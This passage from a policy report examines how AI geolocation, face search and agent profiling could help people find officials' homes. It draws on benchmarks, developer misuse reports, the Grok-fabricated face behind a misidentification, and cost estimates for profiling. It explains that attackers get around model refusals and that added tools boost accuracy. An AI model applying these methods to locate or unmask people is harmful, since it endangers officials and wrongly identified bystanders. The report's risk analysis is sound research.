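Most of the variation seems to come from the photos. The 7% for street views is probably also too high, because 274 of those pictures had readable GPS coordinates printed on them. Gemini 3.8 Flash placed about 348 pictures within 1 km. If it got 274 of those by reading the coordinates, it located only about 74 of the other 4,726, or less than 2%.

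A model's accuracy also depends on how it is prompted and which tools it can use. When Shi and colleagues only asked GPT-5-mini where each photo was taken, it placed 7.6% of them within 1 km of the true location. Web search raised that to 11.1%, and the method of listing clues and then narrowing the area raised it to 17.0%. *GEO-Detective* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) added reverse image search, which looks for similar pictures on the web. This helped most with photos that had few visible clues, and cut the share of "unknown" answers by more than half. Tests that ask a model one plain question therefore underestimate what a determined attacker could do.

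Refusals also lower the scores. GPT-4o gave a usable address for only 13% of the Californian photos, but nearly half of those addresses were within 564 metres of the true location. A low score can mean that a model is unable to locate a photo or that it withholds the answer, and an attacker may get around the withholding. Models also don't withhold locations reliably. *Do Vision-Language Models Respect Contextual Integrity in Location Disclosure?* (Yang, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5 gave a more precise location than human judges thought appropriate for 47.6% of the photos in the study.

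Specialised geolocation systems used to look stronger than general-purpose models, partly because of a flaw in the tests. *Where or Who?* examined five photo collections and found that in four of them, 56% to 98% of the test pictures came from photographers whose other pictures were in the systems' reference data. The systems could therefore match the camera or the photographer's habits instead of the place. The leading system on Flickr photos placed 33% within 1 km using its full database, which contained some of the test photos. Its accuracy fell to 25% when the researchers removed those photos and some random pictures, and to 12% when they instead removed the same number of pictures, including all those by the test photographers.

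This matters for officials because most strangers have no such pictures in a reference collection. But the flaw would help locate someone who had already posted many geotagged photos, since a new photo could match an old one.

### Are newer models better, and are they better than people?

Two tests on the same standard set of about 3,000 Flickr photos show that AI models are getting better at locating photos. In Grainge and colleagues' test, GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, placed 19.1% of the photos within 1 km of the right spot. In *Perceive to Hypothesize, Verify to Ground* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 placed 19.2% within 500 metres, about the same share within a circle a quarter of the area.

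Results in the same paper transferred poorly from one photo set to another. GPT-5.5 beat Gemini 3 Flash on the Flickr photos. But on 2,524 street photos from places where people had checked in on the Foursquare app, Gemini 3 Flash guessed within 500 metres of the correct location for 14.9% of photos, compared with 5.3% for GPT-5.5.

A few very bad guesses can also make a model look less dangerous than it is. In Shi and colleagues' test, Gemini 3 Flash's average error was 521 km, but half its guesses were within 9.2 km. The second figure would matter more to someone trying to find a particular person's town.

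Models now do far better at this than most people, but the best human players are still ahead. In *GeoAgent* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash had a median error of 5 km, compared with 996 km for the human reference. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoGuesser Bench*, compared 23 models with finalists in the world championship of GeoGuessr, an online game in which players guess where a street view is. The game awards up to 5,000 points per guess, and the researchers used this approximation of its scoring, in which d is the error in kilometres:

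score = 5,000 × exp(−10d / 14,917)

The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, averaged 4,352 points, which corresponds to an error of 207 km. The better of the two finalists in each round averaged 4,770, or 70 km. The players had one minute and a map, while the models had no map but could take up to 40 steps to look and move around.

As with naming anonymous accounts, the main change is that the work is now cheap. Shi and colleagues' method cost less than 20 cents a photo.

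### From the neighbourhood to the house

An attacker looking for a judge's home usually knows which city the judge works in, but this doesn't add much because the models are already good at identifying the city. When o3 offered an address for one of the Californian photos, it was in the right metropolitan area 99% of the time, after the researchers had excluded extreme errors. Narrowing the location from a few kilometres to the home itself is harder, and knowing where the courthouse is doesn't help much with that.

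Having many photos might. Suppose each photo gives a 20% chance of a precise guess, and that the chances are independent. The chance of at least one precise guess from n photos is:

1 − 0.8ⁿ

For ten photos that comes to 89%. The real figure would be lower, because ten pictures of the same plain back yard give few more clues than one. The attacker would also have to work out which guess was right. Still, a test that scores one photo at a time understates the risk to a family that posts every week.

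AI can also work out where someone lives by combining details from photos that would not be enough on their own. *What Your Posts Reveal* (2026) describes an AI agent doing this for an invented social media user. One photo showed the name of a housing development, but several cities had one by that name. Small print in a later photo included a district name and a notice about property-management fees. The agent used the district to settle on a city, compared public images of matching developments with the first photo, and took the fee notice as a sign that the user lived there rather than visiting. The example shows that the method can work, but because the user was invented, it gives little evidence of how often it would work on a real family.

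For most judges who own a home under their own name, a photo would reveal little to an attacker that isn't already in property records. The risk is greater for officials who have kept their address out of the records or have recently moved to escape a threat. A relative's picture of the new front porch could reveal where they live. Even if AI identified only the neighbourhood, that could help someone choose between several old addresses on a people-search site.

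Photos taken away from home can reveal a family's routine, such as a gym, a school run or a place of worship. Den Hollander recorded this sort of routine in his file on Judge Salas. Models in Luo and colleagues' test also located these photos more easily. Waiting to post a photo helps protect against someone turning up that day, but the photo can still reveal that the family goes there every Sunday.

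### How face search works

Face search software finds the face in a picture and turns it into an embedding, a long list of numbers like the ones Lermen and colleagues used to compare people's posts. Developers train the software on many photos of the same people, so that two pictures of one person produce similar numbers even if the lighting, the angle or the person's age has changed.

A public face search service has already converted the faces in a large collection of web pictures into numbers. When someone uploads a new face, the service compares its numbers with the stored ones and shows the closest pictures, with links to the pages they came from. The service doesn't need a record of anyone's name, because the name usually appears on the linked page, for example in a staff directory, a news caption or race results.

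A chatbot that can read images has no such collection of faces to search. It may recognise a film star because its training data contained thousands of captioned photos of that person, but it has probably never seen a county clerk. Developers have generally trained their chatbots to decline to name private people from their faces. Without recognising a face, a chatbot can still read a name badge or the nameplate on a judge's bench, and one with web tools may find a page that contains the same picture.

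A chatbot that refuses to name a stranger offers limited protection, because an attacker can use a face search service for that step and a language model for the rest. In 2024, two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, demonstrated this by streaming video from camera glasses to a computer that ran face search on people they met. A language model picked a name out of the pages the search found, and people-search sites supplied details such as home addresses. The students built the system by automating the connections between existing tools, and they did not release their code.

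### How accurate is it?

The best-known independent tests of face recognition come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. In its 2018 evaluation, the best software failed to find the right person in only 0.2% of searches of a database of 26.6 million photos, down from 4% in 2014. These results apply to good-quality portraits, such as police mugshots, of people who were in the database. A blurry frame from a video of a counting room is much harder to match, and no software can find a poll worker whose picture was never collected.

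A larger collection also contains more lookalikes. If the software mistakes two different people for the same person with probability f, a search of N faces will produce about N × f false matches. With f at one in a million and 100 million faces, that is about 100 false matches. A service that always shows its closest results will show strangers when the right person isn't in the collection.

NIST's evaluations don't cover public face search services, which work with whatever pictures they find online. In 2022, *The New York Times* tested one on a dozen of its journalists, with their consent. The service found pictures of all of them, including some they had never seen, even when the search photo showed them in sunglasses or a mask or with their face turned away. Journalists have more pictures online than most people, so the test is a fair guide to what would happen to a judge or an elected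 prosecutor but a poor one for a one-day poll worker.

Masks make face matching harder. In July 2020, NIST added digital masks to photos and tested 89 algorithms that developers had built before the pandemic. The algorithms had to confirm that two photos showed the same person, which is easier than searching a large collection. The best ones failed about 0.3% of the time without masks and about 5% with them. Many other competent algorithms failed 20% to 50% of the time with masks. Masks that covered more of the nose caused more errors. The errors were mostly missed matches, and the rate of false matches stayed steady or fell slightly.

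Developers then adapted, and by the end of 2020 some had cut their error rates on masked faces by up to a factor of ten. A surgical mask is therefore weak protection against good software if the eyes and forehead are visible. A balaclava with dark glasses leaves much less to compare. Some people who want to name masked immigration officers have used AI to draw in the hidden part of the face before searching, but the added nose and mouth are guesses and could match the wrong person.

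### What faces give away about officials and their families

Someone who already knows a judge's name can also use face search, starting with the judge's official portrait, to look for pictures that don't mention the name, such as a wedding album, a sports club's newsletter or a neighbour's photos of a street party. Those pictures may show relatives or places that a search for the judge's name would miss, and a vision-language model could then try to work out where the pictures were taken. None of the studies above tested this combination on officials.

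Election workers face the more familiar danger that a stranger will film them and use face search to look for their name. Success depends heavily on whether a clear photo of the worker appears next to their name somewhere public, and an employer's staff page is enough. A worker with no such photo is hard to identify this way but more likely to be wrongly matched, because the search can return only other people.

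Officials can control only some of these pictures. Schools, relatives, local newspapers and employers post many others, and an estate agent's old listing may still show every room of the house. Even if a judge never posts anything, the judge's face can be easy to search, and a model can compare the judge's front porch with the rest of the neighbourhood.

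## Has AI been used to identify or locate officials?

Since 2025, activists have used AI with face search to identify masked US immigration officers by name. There seems to be no public case in which police, prosecutors or an AI developer said that someone used AI to find an official's home and then threatened or attacked the official there.

The evidence for the known cases ranges from developers' own records to guesswork.

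| Case | AI's part | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers naming masked immigration officers, 2025 | Guessed at the hidden part of each face | Press report, relying on the organiser's account |
| Wrong name for the officer in a Minneapolis shooting, January 2026 | Invented a face | Press reports for the image; only a suspicion that it led to the name |
| Fake consultancy approaching US officials, reported February 2026 | Drafted emails, listed federal offices | Developer's confirmation |
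| Suspected Russian spies targeting Ukrainian officials, reported September 2026 | Compiled target lists, sorted stolen data | Developer's confirmation |
| Hacker targeting European political parties, spring 2026 | Helped run a campaign that included a doxxing platform | Developer's confirmation |
| Threats to a Florida sheriff's office, September 2026 | Received the threats as chat messages | Police allegation |

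### Naming masked immigration officers

Dominick Skinner, an Irish activist living in the Netherlands, founded the website ICE List in June 2025 to publish the names of US immigration staff. In August 2025 he told Politico that he and a group of volunteers had named at least 20 masked officers of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) (Ng, *AI is unmasking ICE officers. Can Washington do anything about it?*). An AI tool guessed what an officer's whole face looked like from a frame of an arrest video, if at least 35% of the face was visible. Volunteers then ran the artificial picture through face search, which often led to a social media profile.

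Skinner himself estimated that about 60% of the results were wrong. At that rate, finding 20 officers would take about 50 matches, and the other 30 would point to the wrong people. Volunteers check each match before posting a name. If they missed one wrong match in ten, the list would include three misidentified people and the 20 officers. ICE did not comment on the accuracy of the names, so the error rate of the published list is unknown.

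Some people who dislike masked policing also distrust the method. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, told Politico that face search is rather unreliable when it starts from an artificial image. Techdirt's *Activists Are Using AI To 'Identify' ICE Officers* rejected the idea that 35% of a face is enough to reconstruct the rest. A 2019 Georgetown study found that some American police departments had used a similar method on suspects, running altered photos and artists' sketches through face recognition.

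AI has supplied only a small share of the published names. ICE List had more than 100 names when Skinner claimed 20 AI identifications. *Reverse Palantir* (Manríquez, 2026) reports that the list had about 2,000 names by early 2026, when Skinner said a Homeland Security employee had given him the details of roughly 4,500 more people. Of those, about 2,500 worked in support roles. The Daily Beast's *Humiliation for DHS as 1,000+ ICE Staffers Out Themselves Online* found that more than 1,000 ICE employees had also named their employer on sites such as LinkedIn.

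The October 2026 hack of Homeland Security exposed far more people. *ICE Agents Hid Behind Masks Under Trump. Europeans Published Their Names Online* (Manríquez, 2026) cites an early count of the 41,191 records that put about 10,000 of them at ICE and 21,000 at the border agency. Another 6,245 belonged to the agency that handles visa and citizenship applications, whose staff don't generally make street arrests. Unlike a staff list, face search can connect a name to one officer in one video.

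ICE is also buying AI to hide its agents' identities. Loftus (2026), in *ICE Is Paying an AI Firm to Hide the Identities of Agents*, reports that ICE told staff in a memo of August 31, 2026, about a "Doxing Mitigation Initiative" run with a security firm that has a $15 million contract with Homeland Security. The memo did not make clear how the software would work. One ICE official feared that the agency would use it to find whistleblowers.

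### The wrong man in Minneapolis

On January 7, 2026, a masked ICE officer shot and killed Renee Good, a 37-year-old US citizen, in her car in Minneapolis. People on X soon asked Grok to remove the officer's mask from frames of bystander video. Grok made up the hidden part of the face, and the pictures spread widely, according to NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026).

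After AI images of an ICE agent went viral, social media users wrongly identified the agent as a Missouri gun shop owner. The man told PolitiFact that he had never been to Minnesota (Tuquero, 2026, *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent*). Accusations filled his Facebook pages, he and his family faced threats, and Meta shut down his accounts, according to Misbar (2026). The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1334* lists at least two uninvolved men as victims.

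It is unclear how much AI contributed to the misidentification. Gizmodo reported that people appeared to be running the fake pictures through face recognition and getting false matches. The gun-shop owner resembles the face in the pictures, but he also shares a name with the publisher of the Minnesota Star Tribune, who had reposted a statement from the newspaper on the day of the shooting. Someone may have taken the name from that repost and then found a man with the same name who resembled the pictures. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) could not determine how the name became attached to them.

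Ordinary research could already uncover the officer's real name. Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem and Vice President JD Vance both mentioned that a car had dragged the same officer the previous June. Tuquero found that Vance's details matched a federal court filing that named the officer. Several news outlets published the name, but the department still refused to confirm it.

### What AI developers have reported

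OpenAI and Anthropic publish reports on people they have caught misusing their models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a small group of ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China, whose users posed as a Hong Kong consultancy. They drafted emails offering paid work to state-level US officials and policy analysts. They also asked ChatGPT where federal offices were, which states had the most federal agencies and officials, and what certain Americans, such as Voice of America hosts, had said in past interviews.

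ChatGPT answered from public sources. The topics OpenAI lists concern workplaces and professional lives, not homes. The emails resembled a foreign intelligence service's recruitment pitch, but OpenAI could not tell whether the users had sent them and found no evidence of any replies.

Another user in the report, who was linked to Chinese law enforcement, asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user's later status reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help.

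Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case that comes closer to locating people. A hacking group, apparently working for Russian intelligence, used Claude to gather public information and build lists of targets. The group broke into at least three companies that run hotel guest Wi-Fi. It combined stolen guest records with data from guests' devices to identify people connected with Ukraine, including government officials. It also took over the WhatsApp accounts of at least two former senior Ukrainian officials and gained access to live camera streams.

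Hotel guest records can show where an official is sleeping, which is more current than anything on a people-search site. But the group got those records by hacking. Claude helped with the hacking and the sorting, and the group used open sources mainly to choose its targets.

Anthropic also describes a French-speaking hacker who attacked European political parties, media and think tanks in the spring of 2026. The hacker's main tool was a purpose-built doxxing platform with its own search engine. In a separate attack, the hacker took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a service that manages political campaigns. The whole campaign ran on AI access stolen from other customers. This is the clearest confirmed link between a developer's model and a doxxing project, though the targets were political organisations rather than judges, prosecutors or election officials.

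Other cases in Anthropic's report involve governments using Claude to watch people. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) concluded that AI mainly made surveillance cheaper in these cases. OpenAI (2025) had similarly written of its own cases that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster".

These reports are poor evidence about lone attackers. Anthropic says it chose its most notable and novel cases, not typical ones, and someone who asked a chatbot for one judge's address would be neither. Each company also sees only activity on its own services, so a person using an open-weight model at home would not appear in either report.

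### Threats and attacks

In the one prominent case involving a chatbot and a threat against officials, the chatbot did not locate anyone. Police in Florida arrested a woman in September 2026 over messages in which she allegedly told Claude that she would shoot up the Lee County Sheriff's Office. Anthropic's monitoring software flagged the messages and its staff alerted the police, according to *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included 'Threats'* (Dellinger, 2026). The sheriff said she used Claude like a diary. A sheriff's office has a public address, so she did not need to look for it.

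Australian police allege that a Sydney man used ChatGPT for code and "coaching" in a breach of court data, according to Information Age's *Sydney man allegedly used ChatGPT in court data breach* (2026). Court data can contain the addresses of judges and witnesses, but there is no sign that he was looking for officials.

Serralta, the Marshals Service director, blamed social media when The Washington Times asked him in March 2026 about threats to judges. He said people had more ways to "say stupid things" and thought they could hide behind a handle. He did not mention AI. The pizza deliveries don't show whether AI was used either, because nobody outside the investigation knows how the senders got the addresses.

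The lack of cases is probably some evidence that attackers rarely use AI to find officials' homes. A chatbot conversation leaves a record on the suspect's account and often on the developer's servers, much as Roske's searches left a history that prosecutors could count. If attackers who reached officials' homes had often used a chatbot to find them, some of those conversations should have turned up in court by now. But few such attackers reach trial, prosecutors rarely need to prove where an address came from, and a minor case could sit in a county court file without attracting a reporter. The cases so far are consistent with AI-assisted searches for officials' homes being uncommon, but also with such searches happening regularly and seldom leading to an arrest.

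### How much have threats to immigration officers risen?

Homeland Security justifies masks partly with figures showing steep rises in violence against ICE officers. The percentages come mostly from very small starting numbers.

| What the figure counts | 2024 | 2025 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assaults on ICE officers, January to June | 10 | 79 | 690% |
| Assaults on ICE officers, January 21 to November 21 | 19 | 238 | 1,153% |
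| Assaults on ICE officers, as announced in January 2026 | 19 | 275 | 1,347% |
| Vehicle attacks, as announced in January 2026 | 2 | 66 | 3,200% |
| Death threats | not published | not published | 8,000% |
| Court cases over assaults on any federal officer, five districts | 129 | 163 | 26% |

The first row comes from Reason's *Tom Homan Defends Masked ICE Agents by Claiming Threats Are Up* (2026), which also reports that the number of federal agents working on deportations grew from 6,000 to over 30,000. Assaults rose about eightfold and agents fivefold, so assaults per agent rose by a little under 60%. That could be an underestimate, because the assault count covers only ICE officers and many of the extra agents came from other agencies.

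The department also gave the same 2024 baseline, 19 assaults, in November and January, although the January comparison, reported by Athrappully (2026) in *DHS*, seems to cover several more weeks. Either nobody assaulted an ICE officer in the last weeks of 2024, or the department extended the comparison without updating the 2024 figure.

The court figures come from *Attacks on ICE up 1,000%?*, in which Queally and Mejia of the Los Angeles Times examined assault cases in Los Angeles, San Diego, Portland, Chicago and Washington. In just over half of the cases, the officer had no physical injury. In 26, an officer had a serious injury or needed medical attention. About 42% of the cases involved shoving, spitting, flailing or thrown water bottles.

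The 26% rise is also an imperfect measure. Charges against January 6 rioters inflated the 2024 number, which makes the rise look smaller than it was. But a former ICE official told the newspaper that prosecutors used to charge hardly anyone unless an encounter turned violent, so part of the rise may come from stricter charging. Assaults have very likely increased, but the danger to each officer has risen far less than tenfold.

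The claim about death threats is the hardest to assess. When the department first made it, in October 2025, it gave neither the number of threats nor the period covered, according to The Washington Times (2025). An 8,000% rise could mean an increase from one threat to 81, or from 100 to 8,100. One of the department's examples, a call to an officer's spouse, was vicious but not a death threat. The caller compared the family to Nazis and hoped their children would "get deported by accident".

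None of these figures includes doxxing. Most of the assaults took place during arrests or protests, where a mask doesn't affect whether someone attacks an officer. The figures therefore provide little evidence about the danger masks are supposed to reduce, which is that a stranger learns an officer's name and goes to the officer's home.

### Is naming an officer doxxing?

Homeland Security treats publishing an officer's name as doxxing. Noem objected when a television interviewer named the officer in the Minneapolis shooting, although the name was already public. ICE says its masks are "for safety, not secrecy", and Republican Senator Thom Tillis argued that a photo of an officer's face can soon lead to threats against their family at home.

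People who publish the names call it accountability. Skinner told Politico that he believes in "public shaming and public accountability". Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that officers who use force in public should expect the public to know who they are. There is also a safety argument for identification, since an FBI bulletin warned, according to Reason, that masked agents make it harder to tell real officers from impostors.

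The two sides are partly arguing about different acts. With an officer's name, a victim can file a complaint, a journalist can look up the officer's record, and a voter can ask why the agency kept him. A home address doesn't help with any of this and only tells people where to go. Skinner says he posts no addresses or contact details and discourages others from doing so. The criminal cases also tend to involve more than a name. In August 2026, for example, a judge sentenced a man to two years and three months in prison for doxxing and harassing an ICE lawyer, according to MyNewsLA's *Judge Sentences Santa Monica Man to Prison for Doxxing ICE Lawyer* (2026).

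The distinction is weaker in practice, because someone who has a name can often buy the address for a few dollars. Skinner concedes that a name is enough to find an officer's personal data. So naming someone can be doxxing too, and whether the exposure is justified depends on the public's need to know. That need is strong when an officer has killed someone and much weaker for a payroll clerk on a leaked staff list.

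Laperruque would let people remove their details from the web, so that officers could still be identified at work but their names would not lead to their addresses. Senator Gary Peters, a Democrat, wants the law to require ICE officers to identify themselves but has serious concerns about private groups using face recognition to identify them. A visible badge number would serve much the same purpose, since a court or complaints body could match it to a name without making the name public online.

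Homeland Security could test whether naming officers leads to harm at home. It knows which of its employees appeared on ICE List and when, and presumably which of them reported threats or unwanted visitors at home. Comparing them with colleagues in similar jobs whose names stayed private would show far more about the risk than another percentage would.

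## How much does AI add to the danger?

Nobody has measured how many threats or attacks AI has made possible, so the argument is about what holds attackers back. AI could add a lot to the danger if the work of finding an official's home is what stops people who hate the official from going there, but it adds little if most of them would never go even with the address.

### The case that AI adds little

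Home addresses were cheap to buy before chatbots could search the web. In *Data Brokers and the Sale of Data on US Military Personnel*, Sherman (2023) describes how a Duke University team bought records on US service members from data brokers for as little as 12 cents each. The records included home addresses, political affiliations and credit ratings. According to Gizmodo, the team approached 12 brokers over a year and obtained records on tens of thousands of people, at no more than 32 cents a person.

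Data brokers list judges too. The Record reports that Incogni, a data-removal company, estimated that people-search sites had probably listed 56% of 270 federal appeals judges, with about 50 judges on five or more sites. Incogni sells protection against such listings, so it benefits from a high estimate. But a judge missing from those sites may still appear in property records. Some officials also publish their own addresses. Public Service Alliance, a group that helps public employees with security, says court documents show that Melissa Hortman's campaign website listed her address.

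In his later essay for EPIC, Sherman compares using a data broker with searching the paper files that brokers copied. Someone who wanted an address from the paper files had to know roughly where the person lived, visit a government office and perhaps wait. A broker's customer can search from anywhere with only a name and sometimes an approximate age. If Sherman is right, officials whose names are public lost most of their practical obscurity when companies digitised the records, years before AI could search them.

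The most dangerous attackers are willing to put in effort. Den Hollander watched the Salas family's house the day before he attacked it, and an extra hour at a computer would hardly have stopped him. Hundreds of federal judges receive threats every year, but there have been only a handful of known attacks on judges at home since 2020. Presumably, many of the people who sent those threats could have bought a judge's address but never tried.

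### The case that AI adds much

A data broker can cheaply supply a named clerk's home address, but it can't tell an attacker which clerk runs an anonymous account or appears in a video. Lermen and colleagues point out that this kind of identification used to take skilled investigators, who saved it for high-value targets. At a few dollars per AI search, low-value targets also become worth pursuing.

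AI also makes up for a lack of skill. Lermen and colleagues cite an experiment by Heiding and colleagues in which AI agents searched public information to write personalised scam emails. People clicked on them about as often as on emails written by human experts. Someone who wants to frighten a county clerk could use similar research to make a message more alarming.

The effort of finding an official's personal details may also give angry people time to calm down. Someone furious about a ruling might give up after half an hour of contradictory listings, but act on an answer that arrives in seconds. None of the studies in this report has tested whether this happens. It is probably the biggest unknown in the argument, because it determines how many people the old obstacles were stopping.

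### A simple model

Both cases fit into one formula:

expected attacks = M × F × A

M is the number of people motivated to harm an official, F is the chance that each can find the official, and A is the chance that someone who finds the official then acts. "Attack" here means any hostile act that reaches the home, from an unordered pizza delivery to a shooting. All the numbers in this table are invented.

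| Official | M | F without AI | F with AI | A | Expected attacks per year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous judge | 200 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.001 | 0.180 → 0.190 | +6% |
| Unknown clerk | 2 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.001 | 0.0004 → 0.0012 | three times as many |

AI triples the clerk's risk but leaves it far below the judge's. It adds 0.01 expected attacks for the judge and 0.0008 for the clerk. So if there are more than about a dozen such clerks for every famous judge, most of the additional attacks fall on clerks, though no individual clerk would notice much difference.

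Because F can't rise above 1, the formula also implies that better searching with AI can multiply attacks by at most 1/F. For the famous judge, that means an increase of at most 11%. If people-search sites were the only way to find an appeals judge, Incogni's 56% would allow an increase of up to 79%. The real limit is lower because property records and news coverage are other ways to find a judge.

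The three terms also affect each other. People who succeed only because AI made the search easy may be less determined than those who would have managed anyway. If the clerk's new finders were a quarter as likely to act as the old ones, expected attacks would rise by half instead of tripling. But easy searching could also raise M by bringing in people who would otherwise never have started. If M doubled while the other numbers stayed as in the table, the clerk's risk would rise sixfold.

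Attackers can also share what they find. Counter Extremism Project's *The Continuing Threat of Doxing as an Extremist Tactic* describes a list of "high-value targets" that extremists circulated, with home or business addresses of politicians, judges, journalists and doctors and a call to violence. In July 2025 federal prosecutors charged an alleged associate of the extremist network Terrorgram with soliciting the murder of federal officials and doxxing them. Only one person has to find an address that everyone else can then read. If M people search independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

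1 − (1 − F)ᴹ

With ten people searching for the clerk, that chance is already 89% when F is 0.2, and AI raises it to almost 100%. With two people searching, AI raises it from 36% to 84%. So among people who publish their findings, AI matters most when few of them are searching.

Counting attacks leaves out the harm caused by fear. The American Accountability Foundation, a right-wing group, has published online "watchlists" with photos and personal details of at least 175 federal employees, according to Route Fifty's *Threats against public servants increased over 35 times* (2025). Some of those employees became depressed or avoided leaving home. The formula would assign zero to these harms and to the hour that one federal judge spent considering a different ruling for the family's safety.

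### What it costs to profile 1,000 people

Chen and colleagues timed their agent and the doctoral students who competed with it. The table scales their figures up to 1,000 finished profiles.

| Who did the search | Hours for 1,000 profiles | Wrong facts in 1,000 profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Doctoral students | 304 | none |
| Agent using GPT-4o | 88 | about 5,300 |
| Agent using GPT-4.1 | 225 | about 20,900 |
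| Agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro | 349 | about 6,700 |

The profiles by Gemini 2.5 Pro would cost less than $3,000 in total, and Gemini seldom refused requests, but it took longer per person than the students did. GPT-4o was faster and would do 304 hours of work in 88 hours. However, it refused 30% of requests, so a list of 1,000 names would produce only about 700 profiles. Those profiles would probably also cost less than $3,000, since GPT-4o processed about 40% less text than Gemini.

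Paying people $20 an hour for 304 hours would cost about $6,100, so using AI would save roughly half. Other advantages matter more to someone planning harm. Using an agent avoids the risk that a hired researcher will ask what the profiles are for, and ten copies running at once would finish in under 35 hours, even at Gemini's pace.

An attacker who wants only addresses would do better to buy them from the brokers. At the prices the Duke team paid, 1,000 records would cost $120 to $320. The agent is worth its higher price for information that brokers don't sell, such as someone's routines.

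Few lone attackers need 1,000 profiles. Vance Boelter's notebooks named more than 45 officials. At the students' pace, 45 profiles would take less than 14 hours, so AI would have saved him a weekend of work at most. It would save far more for a foreign government or an extremist group that wants a very long list. Profiling all 8,760 local election officials whom the Brennan Center invited to its 2026 survey would take people about 2,700 hours, which is more than a year of full-time work. At Gemini's price, it would cost less than $26,300.

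Such a list would contain many mistakes. At 92% accuracy, a GPT-4o profile contains about five wrong facts, and a Gemini profile about seven. Mistakes about location could do the most damage, and only 80% of GPT-4o's location claims and 83% of Gemini's were correct, even though naming the right city was enough to count. If each of 1,000 profiles made one claim about where the person lives, 170 to 200 of those claims would be wrong.

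Checking one broker against another may not catch errors, because brokers sell data to each other. *Hidden Errors in Big Data* (2026) compares companies' property data with official records of home sales in Cook County, Illinois. When a sale was missing from one company's data, it was also missing from a second company's 97% of the time. If two sites are each wrong about 20% of addresses, both will be wrong about the same person 4% of the time if their errors are independent, but 20% of the time if one site copied the other. In the copied case, an AI agent that treats the second site as confirmation will report those wrong addresses with confidence.

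### Who becomes easier to find

AI should add the most danger for people who were previously hard for attackers to find, such as local election staff. The Public Service Alliance and the Impact Project, a research group, have mapped threats against public employees, mostly from news stories. Local officials make up about a third of the targets, according to *Public Service in America* (Ulloa and André, 2026). The map shows eight incidents in 2015 and 291 in 2025, but some of that increase may come from greater press attention.

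Ulloa and André also found that public servants in seven battleground states were more likely than those elsewhere to receive threats from outside their state. AI-assisted search helps distant attackers most, because they have to rely on what a search turns up, while a neighbour can recognise a poll worker at the supermarket or follow them home.

Other people's posts expose officials' relatives. One email in Ulloa and André's data went to a city commissioner's wife and threatened the couple's three children. It included the family's address, a photo of the house and the children's ages. Chen and colleagues' agent was better at identifying relationships than locations. With Gemini, 98% of its claims about family, friends and professional contacts were correct, but many of those contacts were probably fellow academics, who are easier to find than a judge's relatives.

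Relatives often can't remove the source either. Chen and colleagues analysed the reaction to a post by a Chinese student whose university had published students' names, courses and photos in promotional articles. The university had overruled the student's objection. A judge's daughter who wins a prize at college could face the same problem, however careful her parents have been.

Outdated records give some protection to people who have recently moved. *How Fast Stored Household Assignments Go Stale* (2026) used North Carolina voter rolls to simulate a company that recorded exactly who lived together in 2018. Eight years later, the recorded household was still exactly right for only 32% of the people who remained on the rolls. That figure overstates how quickly addresses go out of date, because a household record also becomes inexact when a grown child moves out. An AI agent can weaken the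 protection by checking old listings against newer clues, unless those are also out of date.

Without AI, officials known only by a photo are the hardest to find. If face search raised a stranger's chance of finding a masked agent from 1% to 20%, expected attacks on that agent would rise twentyfold, a far bigger multiple than for any official whose name is public.

### Harm to people wrongly identified

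The formula counts only attacks on the intended target. Counting attacks on bystanders requires a second version, in which F is the chance of picking the wrong person. AI can raise both the chance of finding the right person and the chance of picking the wrong one, because it produces a name where an unskilled searcher would have given up.

Wen and Li's six strongest agents got most names wrong until the researchers kept only the high-confidence answers. Whether a bystander gets hurt therefore depends partly on whether users take the time to discard low-confidence answers, which people posting within hours of a shooting are not patient enough to do.

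The Missouri gun-shop owner wrongly named as the officer in the Minneapolis shooting found it hard to undo the damage. Meta removed his personal Facebook account and quickly rejected his appeal, according to PolitiFact. The Minnesota Star Tribune, whose publisher shares his name, had to state publicly that the officer had no known connection with the newspaper. Experts told NPR that an AI-enhanced picture can look clear even when the AI has invented the details, so it may persuade people more than the blurry original.

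Wrong addresses also put people in danger. A family that buys a judge's old house can be targeted by people looking for the judge. In some ways the family is worse off than the judge, because the Marshals don't protect them, the federal judicial privacy law doesn't cover them, and they may not know why anyone would come to their door.

### Using the same tools for defence

An official can run the same kind of search on their own name. Of the volunteers Chen and colleagues profiled, 75% found information published without their consent. The researchers helped several send erasure requests to the original publishers, using the agent's findings as evidence. The publishers removed the material, and the copies on other sites came down too. Many American officials have no comparable legal right to demand erasure, so they may find information they can't get removed.

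Audits favour the defender in one respect, because a judge can immediately spot the seven or so wrong facts in their own profile, while an attacker has to check for them. Profiling the roughly 2,800 judges whom the Marshals protect would cost under $8,400, at less than $3 each, so the courts could afford to repeat it every few months.

Older tools need more checking. Participants in *Measuring the Accuracy and Effectiveness of PII Removal Services* (2025) reviewed the broker records that commercial data-removal services had found for them, and marked only 41.1% as correct. An official who relied on such a service could spend time deleting a stranger's details while their own stayed online. Storing the audits is also dangerous, because a collection of profiles of every federal judge would be worth stealing. The October 2026 hack of Homeland Security shows that government systems don't always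 keep such files safe.

Investigators can also use AI to trace people who send threats, but the government may define threats very broadly. Immigration and Customs Enforcement pays contractors millions of dollars to search Facebook, Instagram and X around the clock for posts it considers a threat to its agents or its mission, according to Raw Story's *ICE builds round-the-clock hunt to unmask online accounts* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation. The searches also pick up criticism. Almost any opposition to an agency's work could count as a threat to its "mission". Unmasking the critics would expose people who had done nothing illegal.

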